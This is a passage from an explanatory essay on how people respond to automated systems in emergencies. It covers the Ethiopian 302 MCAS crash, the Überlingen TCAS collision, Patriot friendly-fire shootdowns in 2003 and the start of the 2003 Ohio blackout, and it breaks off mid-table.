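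On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the 737 MAX flight manual. The new text described the effects of a wrong angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim. It required pilots to follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Boeing also issued a bulletin, which Ethiopian Airlines distributed to its pilots.

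Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 in total. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB), reconstructs the flight second by second. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right showed about 15, and the stick shaker started.

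The captain engaged the autopilot on the third try. The wrong sensor reading had led a computer to calculate a minimum safe speed that was far too high, so the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed. The autopilot disconnected itself after about half a minute. Four seconds later the flaps were up and MCAS activated.

The rest of the flight lasted less than four minutes:

| Time since first activation | Event |
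|---|---|
| 0:00–0:09 | MCAS moves the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 0:14 | Captain trims nose up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 0:22 | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims nose up for nine seconds, ending at 2.3 units |
| 0:38 | First officer sets the switches to cutout |
| 0:43 | MCAS sends another command, but the stabilizer does not move |
| 1:21 | Overspeed warning starts |
| 1:49–1:54 | First officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it is not working |
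| About 3:11 | Switches are back in the normal position, and the crew makes two brief nose-up trim inputs |
| 3:21 | MCAS moves the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1 unit |
| 3:44 | Recordings end |

The cutout stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer any further but left the stabilizer about where the first activation had put it. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. They could hold the nose up better when both pulled, but then neither was free to turn the trim wheel.

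The trim wheel was also hard to turn. The pull on the column raised the elevator, and the resulting air load on the stabilizer resisted movement. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the investigators' analysis, which describes tests in a simulator and on a control rig. With the aircraft equally out of trim, even one full turn was extremely difficult at both 340 and 220 knots, and restoring normal trim took about 40 turns. Pilots can lighten the load by letting the column forward for a moment, but the nose then drops. The aircraft was only 1,500 feet above the airfield when the first officer set the switches to cutout, but it had climbed to about 6,200 feet above it by the time the crew restored power.

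It would have been safer to trim the nose up electrically before cutting power to the trim motor. Boeing's bulletin mentioned this option in a note, but the checklist and the pilots' training called for cutting the power first. A pilot who responded quickly, as trained, could therefore lose the electric trim while still needing it.

When the crew of flight 302 restored power to the trim motor, they regained electric trim but also allowed MCAS to activate again. The captain of flight 043 had also restored power, but returned the switches to cutout when the fault came back. The crew of flight 302 trimmed only briefly and tried the autopilot again. Ten seconds after they restored power, MCAS activated and the nose dropped. The crew could not pull out of the dive, and all 157 people aboard died.

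The crew needed time both to use the cutout switches and to undo what MCAS had already done to the stabilizer, which they never managed to do.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First activation to cutout** | Several activations | Never used | 38 seconds |
| **First activation to end of flight** | Continued to Jakarta | About 9 minutes | 3 minutes 44 seconds |
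| **Competing alarms** | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreements, control-feel light | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreements, bank-angle warning | Stick shaker, master caution, anti-ice light, ground-proximity and overspeed warnings; probably also airspeed and altitude messages |
| **Knowledge of MCAS** | None, but knew about the new sensor | None, and no record of the previous crew's cutout | Airline had distributed a bulletin on the fault and the procedure |
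| **In the cockpit** | Two pilots and a third MAX pilot | Two pilots | Two pilots, one with 361 hours |
| **Main actions** | Electric trim, cutout, hand trim | Electric trim, flaps out and in again | Brief electric trim, cutout, failed hand trim, power restored |
| **Result** | Landed safely | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

### What certification assumed about pilots

Before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly. Boeing classed the hazard in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The system therefore had to meet a lower standard of reliability than a rating of "hazardous" or "catastrophic", the next categories up, would have required.

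The rating depended on assumptions about the pilots. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column. It also assumed that they would act immediately to remove the force, without needing exceptional skill or strength, and would follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure if the movement continued. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions. The guidance gave no response time in seconds for retrimming, but was based on the forces not lasting for a "significant duration".

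The two crews that crashed started trimming 11 and 14 seconds after MCAS first activated, by which time it had finished its full movement. The Ethiopian captain was already pulling on the column, but he trimmed for only two seconds and recovered 0.2 of the 2.5 lost units of trim. Investigators noted that pilots normally use the trim switch for two or three seconds at a time, so he may have responded out of habit. The forces treated as brief in the guidance lasted for most of the remaining flight.

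Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. It did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the test pilots had no stick shaker or disagreeing instruments to deal with. The airline crews had to pick out the stabilizer movement from among these other symptoms. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, said that neither accident crew reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

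The symptom also differed from the one in the checklist. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS stopped after ten seconds or whenever a pilot trimmed against it. In findings quoted by AirInsight, Indonesian investigators noted that nothing in the cockpit directly linked the movement to the runaway stabilizer procedure, and that training for the new aircraft had not covered the procedure again. They judged it inappropriate to rely on crews to carry it out from memory.

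Aircraft designers can't allow people as much time as nuclear designers do, because a fault in the air may need a response within seconds. Designers who rely on pilots to respond that fast need evidence that they can do it with all the accompanying alarms sounding. The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to account for every alert that might accompany a fault, and to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also asked for cockpit tools that show crews the most urgent action.

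### How much weight to give the crews' mistakes

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause of the Ethiopian crash, and listed contributing factors concerning Boeing's design, training and communication. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, helped with the inquiry but objected that these findings left out the crew's role.

The BEA's strongest objections concern the 76 seconds between the start of the stick shaker and the first MCAS activation. When the stick shaker activates, pilots should turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle. The checklist for disagreeing airspeeds requires the same, followed by a set nose angle and 80% engine power. The crew followed neither procedure, and the engines stayed near 94%. The BEA argued that excessive speed and insufficient trim together made the control column and manual trim wheel unmanageable.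 It also pointed to poor communication between the pilots and suggested that events had overwhelmed the first officer.

The Ethiopian investigators had explanations for some of these actions. Boeing's training manual recommended using the autopilot as much as possible in abnormal situations. The bulletin issued after flight 610 referred to a sensor failure "during manual flight only", so the captain may have thought that engaging the autopilot would fix the problem. He would have been partly right, since MCAS could not operate with the autopilot on. As for the speed, the automatic throttle should have reduced power after takeoff, but the wrong sensor reading prevented this without triggering an alert. The captain's display marked his speed as dangerously low even as the displayed speed rose.

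The investigators also attributed the stiff trim wheel to the pull on the column rather than to speed. Their test at 220 knots suggests slowing down after the cutout would not have been enough to free the wheel. The test doesn't refute the BEA's point about trim, because more electric trim before the cutout would have reduced the pull. Pilots who repeated the flight in a simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming until the force went away, although this took longer than a normal trim input.

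The BEA and the Ethiopian investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The BEA accepted the manufacturer's conclusion that something, most likely a bird, had hit it. The Ethiopian investigators found no bird remains by the runway and thought the manufacturer had not examined possible electrical faults.

The NTSB (2022) published its comments after the Ethiopian report left them out. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design. But the French and American critics did not dispute Boeing's part in the accident, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

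Ethiopian Airlines' chief executive had earlier said that the pilots followed the recommended procedures, Australian Aviation reported. They did so when they cut power to the trim motor, but they later restored it, which the FAA's new instructions ruled out. The BEA is right that the crew's earlier choices made recovery harder. But in its safety case, Boeing relied on pilots to contain an MCAS failure, and none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Their mistakes are evidence against that assumption as well as against their own performance.

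### Whether hiding MCAS caused the crashes

Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training. The argument for omitting such a function is that pilots have little use for a description of software that only adjusts the aircraft's handling in unusual conditions. If it fails, they see an unwanted stabilizer movement, and they already have a procedure for that. Extra detail might even distract them from the procedure.

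The Indonesian findings undermine this argument, because the failure did not look like the one pilots had trained for. Euronews (2019) reported Indonesia's final conclusion that flight 610 crashed because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to MCAS malfunctions. This is plausible for flight 610, whose crew stopped MCAS with the flaps and then unknowingly reactivated it.

Secrecy about MCAS cannot explain all three outcomes, because the crew of flight 043 recovered without knowing about it and the crew of flight 302 did not recover even though they had access to a procedure. Flight 043 also had a third pilot, while flight 302 had a much larger sensor error and its crew had less time.

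It is also unclear how much of the bulletin's information the flight 302 crew had taken in. The BEA noted that the airline distributed the information only through an electronic document system, which could not confirm that pilots had read and understood it. The first officer may have suggested using the cutout switches because he had read the bulletin, or because he remembered the older runaway-stabilizer procedure.

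Disclosure may still have helped the Ethiopian crew recognize the fault, since they reached the switches in 38 seconds, while the crew of Lion Air flight 610 never did in nine minutes. The bulletin was not clear enough about how to recover the aircraft, especially the need to trim before cutting the power. The Ethiopian investigators faulted Boeing for not answering the airline's questions about this guidance. Better information in the cockpit might also have helped, and researchers have used simulated control rooms to test ways of making automation visible.

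### The redesign and later rules

Boeing changed MCAS so that a wrong sensor reading would be much less likely to activate it and a crew could cope better if one did. According to Boeing's 2019 description of the new software, MCAS activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and only once in response to a wrong reading. Its movement is also limited to what pilots can overcome by pulling on the control column. This limit matters most for a crew that is slow to diagnose the fault, because they can keep flying while they work it out. Boeing also revised its manuals and pilot training.

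Congress has since passed a law that bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has assumed realistic pilot response times, based on test data or other validated methods and on scientific consensus about human performance. The ban takes effect only once the FAA has issued certain related regulations. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems, including flight controls.

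In June 2026 the FAA proposed further changes to airliner certification, which the US Department of Transportation describes as deregulatory and likely to cut costs. *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), from the aviation trade association NATA, highlights provisions on cabin interiors, evacuation, signs and security. None of these provisions deals with how quickly pilots respond to a fault.

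## Collision warnings and missile batteries that give people seconds to decide

The Ethiopian crew had almost four minutes between the first MCAS activation and the crash, but pilots on a collision course, or soldiers who see a missile heading for them, have about a minute at most. Over southern Germany in 2002, an airliner's crew descended when their collision-avoidance system correctly told them to climb, and 71 people died in the collision that followed. Aviation authorities then told pilots to obey the automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries misidentified two allied aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew. Advisers to the US military later asked for more human control over such systems.

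### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. It needs no equipment on the ground. About once a second, the unit in each aircraft interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The unit uses the replies to estimate the time until each nearby aircraft is at its closest, which is roughly the distance between the two aircraft divided by their closing speed.

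Crews first get a traffic advisory, which tells them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. A basic climb or descent advisory calls for 1,500 feet a minute, and TCAS assumes the pilot will respond within five seconds.

The TCAS units on the two aircraft exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If one unit has already selected a climb, its message rules out a climb for the other. If both select the same direction simultaneously, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. TCAS is also designed to avoid, where possible, manoeuvres that make the aircraft cross each other's altitude. Over Germany, the two airliners were only about 50 feet apart in altitude, so TCAS instructed the slightly lower one to descend and the other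 to climb.

TCAS does not move the controls, so it depends on both crews to follow its instructions. A crew that flies opposite to its instruction creates more danger than one that does nothing, because it follows the other aircraft into the airspace meant for that aircraft's escape.

### The collision over Überlingen

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision near Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev Tu-154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet and closing at about 710 knots.

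One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. The remaining controller was working at two desks on two radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus was approaching another airport. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode without the usual visual conflict alarm and had switched off the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

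| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advice to climb, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
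| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. If the Tupolev crew had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed hundreds of feet below them. The controller gave his instruction about a minute too late to keep the required separation, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

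TCAS could sometimes reverse its advice when a crew flew the wrong way. The version on these aircraft could do so only when they were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. This limit prevented frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its advice. A later version, TCAS II 7.1, has improved logic for this situation.

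### Why the Tupolev crew kept descending

When TCAS advised a climb, seven seconds after the captain heard the controller, his colleague was already starting to descend. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. It suggested three possible reasons for the captain's choice but could not determine which applied. He may have had high expectations of controllers, doubted whether TCAS could justify departing from an instruction, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advice.

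One passage in the Tupolev's operating manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory, but others described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller has priority when available. The Tupolev crew had taken theory lessons and passed a test, but they had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator. The Boeing crew had, but never with an advisory that contradicted a controller.

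The copilot who twice pointed out the advice to climb sat behind the other pilots and had no assigned duties on the flight. The captain, an instructor with a senior position in the company, had made his decision without consulting anyone. The controller then repeated the instruction, which seemed to confirm the captain's decision.

The repetition added little evidence, because the controller knew nothing about either advisory and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. The Boeing's descent appeared on his screen only eight seconds before the collision. The pilots could not settle the matter by looking outside either, because at night they had almost no means of judging the other aircraft's height or distance, and an aircraft on a collision course stays at the same point in the window until it suddenly appears larger. The BFU thought the captain's decision was understandable from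 his point of view. But TCAS had the most current information about the Boeing's altitude, and only TCAS was also advising the Boeing's crew.

### The rule and how often pilots follow it

In October 2002 the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller had told them. Under current guidance from the airline association IATA, pilots must do so and notify the controller immediately. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) describes the same duty.

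Pilots can still depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. The Tupolev manual, for example, gave ground-proximity warnings priority over TCAS. But the BFU wanted an absolute ban on manoeuvring opposite to the advisory. A pilot told to climb may have a good reason not to, but usually has no reason to descend, and descending undermines the other crew's attempt to avoid a collision.

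Many pilots do not fly the manoeuvre correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, used radar recordings from core European airspace to measure how pilots responded. The recordings covered 12 months and about nine million flight hours, according to *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). FlightGlobal reported the results for 1,184 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, pilots were following the first advisory correctly in 38% of cases, not following it in nearly 24%, and flying in the opposite direction in 33%.

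Under this test, a pilot who moved the right way but too slowly counted as not following the advisory. HindSight (2020), Eurocontrol's safety magazine, explained that the radar could also register an event up to three seconds late, which matters because the pilot is allowed five seconds to begin responding. Compliance with some kinds of advisory improved after 12 seconds. But slow reactions and late radar cannot explain the whole result, because correct compliance with advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long they lasted. Opposite responses to these advisories reached 22%.

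Other measurements give higher figures. In radar data from the United States, pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories, and an earlier European analysis found 59% compliance for the two combined. The differences may come as much from how studies define compliance as from how pilots behaved.

How much danger the failures cause is also unclear. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories told pilots to level off. Such advisories typically occur when an aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude while another flies at the next level. The pilot often intends to level off anyway, so the advisory can seem like a nuisance. The Eurocontrol analysts found some cases in which an incorrect response greatly reduced the separation between aircraft, but too few to draw a statistically significant conclusion.

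The radar study did not investigate why pilots did not comply, according to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) surveyed pilots, and their answers suggest that gaps in training may be part of the reason. According to the summary in *TCAS RA Survey*, training covered the more demanding advisories, such as those that make an aircraft cross the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time. About 5% of the pilots who had been involved in an event where a crew did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

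The rarity of advisories must make this worse. In the radar study, there was one advisory lasting eight seconds or more for every 7,600 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine or ten years. Without simulator practice, most pilots would be flying the manoeuvre almost for the first time. Airbus offers one function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre, including through the autopilot, and another that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace.

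### How ACAS X computes its advice

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS as a long set of rules and thresholds. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a table that a computer calculates before any flight. The designers describe an encounter by quantities such as the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time until they are closest. They estimate how likely each situation is to lead to another, allowing for pilots who respond late or differently. They also assign penalties to near-collisions, alerts and changes of advice.

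The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For every situation *s* it finds the lowest expected cost, *J*(*s*):

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s′*) ]

Here *a* is a possible piece of advice (or none), *C* is its immediate cost and *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next. In flight, the unit can only estimate the current situation from its sensors, so it looks up the costs for every situation that fits the readings, weights them by probability and picks the advice with the lowest average cost.

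Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert. Early in an encounter, the chance of a collision is 1 in 20,000 if the unit waits and 1 in 50,000 if it alerts. The average penalty is 0.5 for waiting and 1.2 for alerting, so the unit waits. A few seconds later, the chance of a collision is 1 in 5,000 if it waits and 1 in 20,000 if it alerts. The average penalty is now 2 for waiting and 1.5 for alerting, so the unit alerts.

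This is the same kind of calculation as the override rule, but engineers do it years before the emergency and for millions of situations. It can reduce unnecessary alerts, which might make pilots less reluctant. But ACAS X still needs the crew to respond unless an autopilot flies the manoeuvre. The version for crewed helicopters alerts earlier than TCAS and can also advise turns.

Pilots still have to use their own judgement near the ground, where TCAS suppresses resolution advisories. For a descending Tupolev, it does so below 900 feet. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at low altitude near Washington, and researchers have since studied whether ACAS X could issue advisories at lower altitudes. The NTSB has also recommended that spoken traffic advisories include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending.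 This would help pilots who get no instruction know where to look.

### How a Patriot battery classified a Tornado

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose radar tracks objects and whose computer classifies them as aircraft or kinds of missile. In 2003 its main task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

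The computer classified a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. A friendly aircraft carries a transponder that replies with the right code. A missing reply doesn't prove that an object is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the battery may not have the right codes.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply, got none and fired. The missile killed both of the Tornado's crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure,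 that its crew did not know about. The aircraft also had an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The classification criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. Seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the computer fired without human approval.

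The crew had about one minute to decide. Their IFF check was less reassuring than it might seem, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track. A single broken transponder could therefore mislead both the computer and the crew. They could not tell from the screen whether the track was a missile or a friendly aircraft that had failed to reply because of a fault.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They were wrong to accept the computer's classification, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed them. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004),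 found that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed, but it counted those rules among the causes.

### Automatic and semi-automatic firing

Patriot has two main engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and waits for an operator to approve, which corresponds to level 5 of the scale described earlier. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is closer to level 6. Designers included the automatic mode because several ballistic missiles may arrive at once, leaving too little time to approve each shot.

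A person fired at the Tornado, but the second shootdown shows how easily people can lose track of what the automatic mode will do. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the engagement system was in automatic mode while the launchers were on standby. When a false missile track appeared, the crew was ordered to bring the launchers to ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but once the launchers were ready, the system fired by itself. The order had sounded like a preparation, and the operators could have used their veto only if they had realised they needed it before they obeyed.

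The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one. But the Board also found that the largely automatic operating protocol, the displays and the software were poorly suited to the conditions. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

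With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier produces dangerous errors. Suppose it recognised every real ballistic missile but mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for one. It would display about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be friendly aircraft. Almost any symbol for an anti-radiation missile was likely to be false, though the battery that shot down the Tornado could not have been sure of that in the first days of the war. Aircraft usually launch these missiles, and Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion.

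The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted measures to reduce the need for split-second judgements, including a repair of the encrypted IFF mode, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better information sharing between air-defence systems. The British inquiry led to similar recommendations, such as an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

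John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he doubts that putting a person in charge is enough. Like Bainbridge, he notes that people are poor monitors. He concludes that an automated weapon in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. An operator needs little skill to approve a recommendation but a great deal to find the one in a hundred that is wrong. Hawley's argument is compatible with the Board's, but it makes the Board's training requirement much more important than the extra button.

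### Later shootdowns

People with more control over the decision have made similar mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The downed jet's two crew members ejected and survived. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), investigators found that the commanding officer's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had.

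*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the investigation also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Equipment therefore contributed, but a person decided to fire when the available information did not support it. In the Tornado case, by contrast, investigators found that the crew had followed the rules. Telling the cruiser's crew to use more judgement would not have helped much unless they also had the training and working equipment to judge well.

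Automation also played only a limited part when an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. According to Iran's official report, the unit had not realigned its radar after moving, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction, and the operator fired without permission after failing to reach his command. Canadian investigators criticised the report for offering too little evidence. If the report is right, the radar processed its signals properly but gave a false direction because people had set it up wrongly, and a person then decided to fire.

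*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines this case alongside Patriot and Iran Air flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending; the crew would have done better to believe the system.

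### Why pilots should obey and missile crews should question

The override rule helps explain the different instructions. A needless climb changes the aircraft's altitude and gives the pilot a few moments of extra work, while ignoring a necessary one may kill hundreds of people. Even if 999 out of 1,000 advisories were unnecessary, overriding them all would reduce total harm only if a needless manoeuvre did more than about a thousandth of the harm of a collision. A missile crew that accepts a false classification kills the people in the aircraft, so wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding the system both do severe harm, and the probability of error matters much more.

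| | TCAS advisory | Patriot classification in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of obeying a false alarm** | A brief change of altitude | The death of a friendly crew |
| **Cost of ignoring a true alarm** | A possible collision | The loss of the battery or the people it protects |
| **Independent evidence** | Very little, especially at night | Other radars, flight routes and headquarters, if the battery can reach them |
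| **Effect of waiting** | Less room to escape with each second | New flight data, but great danger if the missile is real |
| **Who relies on obedience** | The other aircraft's crew | Nobody in the aircraft under threat |

Pilots and Patriot crews differ in what independent evidence they can get, which matters as much as the difference in the consequences of a mistake. A pilot who questions TCAS has little to consult except a controller with older information. A Patriot crew could have learned from headquarters that a group of allied aircraft was returning to base. Asking the crew to use their judgement without that information would mostly have added delay. Even with it, they might not have made the right decision, because operators can still make commission errors, in which they follow an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong.

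The TCAS advisories given to two converging aircraft also depend on each other. If each crew followed its advisory only when it agreed, neither could count on the other to comply, even if both crews were usually right. A Patriot operator can hold fire without creating this problem, because the approaching aircraft is not manoeuvring on the assumption that the battery will fire.

The case for human control is weaker when many missiles arrive at once. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design, and it expected future conflicts to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time. If a crew spends a minute examining each of dozens of missile tracks, it may not reach the last one before that missile lands. Commanders may therefore need to let the system engage ballistic missiles automatically but require human approval before it fires on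 tracks that could be friendly aircraft, although this depends on the same classification that failed in 2003.

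## Cutting off customers to save the grid in Ohio and Texas

Operators can sometimes save most of a failing power grid by disconnecting some of its customers. They have to choose between doing harm themselves and risking a greater loss. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio disconnected nobody, and a blackout spread across an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. On 15 February 2021, operators in Texas ordered five rounds of cuts in 40 minutes and kept the grid running. In both emergencies, overriding the automation meant disconnecting customers by hand before automatic controls acted.

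### Why disconnecting some customers can save the rest

A grid stores very little electricity, so generators must produce power at the moment customers use it. North American generators turn in step to produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Low frequency makes turbines vibrate and can break their blades, so protection systems disconnect generators before this happens, which makes the shortage worse. Load shedding, or deliberately disconnecting customers, brings demand down to what the remaining generators can supply.

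Transmission lines can overload even when the frequency is normal. Current heats a line, and the hot metal stretches and sags. If the line gets too close to a tree, it short-circuits and a protection system disconnects it. Its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines, which also heat up. Operators usually respond by changing which generators supply the power, but sometimes only a cut in demand near the overloaded lines will help. To guard against such failures, operators are supposed to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line or generator. In 2003, they had 30 minutes to restore this margin after losing it.

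Automatic load shedding uses relays that disconnect blocks of customers when a measurement crosses a limit. Under-frequency relays typically make their first cut at about 59.3 Hz, and under-voltage relays act when the local voltage drops to around 90% of normal. In manual load shedding, control room operators order a cut of a specific number of megawatts (MW), and utilities choose which circuits to disconnect. Relays are faster, but each type responds only to the quantity it measures, so an under-frequency relay does not respond to an overloaded line.

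### How FirstEnergy lost track of its own lines

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio. On the afternoon of the blackout, its operators were already worried about low voltage and were phoning power plants for help, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 13:31 FirstEnergy lost a large generator near Cleveland.

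Shortly after 14:14, the control room's alarm software stalled, and nothing warned the operators. The rest of the computer system kept collecting correct measurements, so the operators could still have checked their lines. But this meant searching through many screens, which they had no reason to do while they thought the alarms were working.

Two servers failed, at 14:41 and 14:54, and automatically paged the company's computer staff. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. The staff restarted one server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

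The regional coordinator, MISO, oversaw 37 grid areas, including FirstEnergy's. Its software estimated the state of the whole network and calculated which further outages would cause overloads. At about 12:15 the software gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, which happened every five minutes, to find the fault. He corrected it but forgot to turn the runs back on before going to lunch. MISO staff noticed at about 14:40, but wrong information about a second line kept the software from working until 15:41.

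Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing lines, and other people were phoning to say so.

| Time | On the grid | What reached FirstEnergy's operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about it at 14:32 and again at 15:19 |
| 15:05 | A tree contact disconnects the Harding–Chamberlin line | No alarm |
| 15:32 | A tree contact disconnects the Hanna–Juniper line | From 15:35, power plants and another control centre report disturbances, and MISO calls about an overload |
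| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good | AEP calls about it at 15:45 |
| 15:39–15:59 | Smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland begin to fail | At 15:56, a second regional coordinator, PJM, warns that the Sammis–Star line is overloaded |
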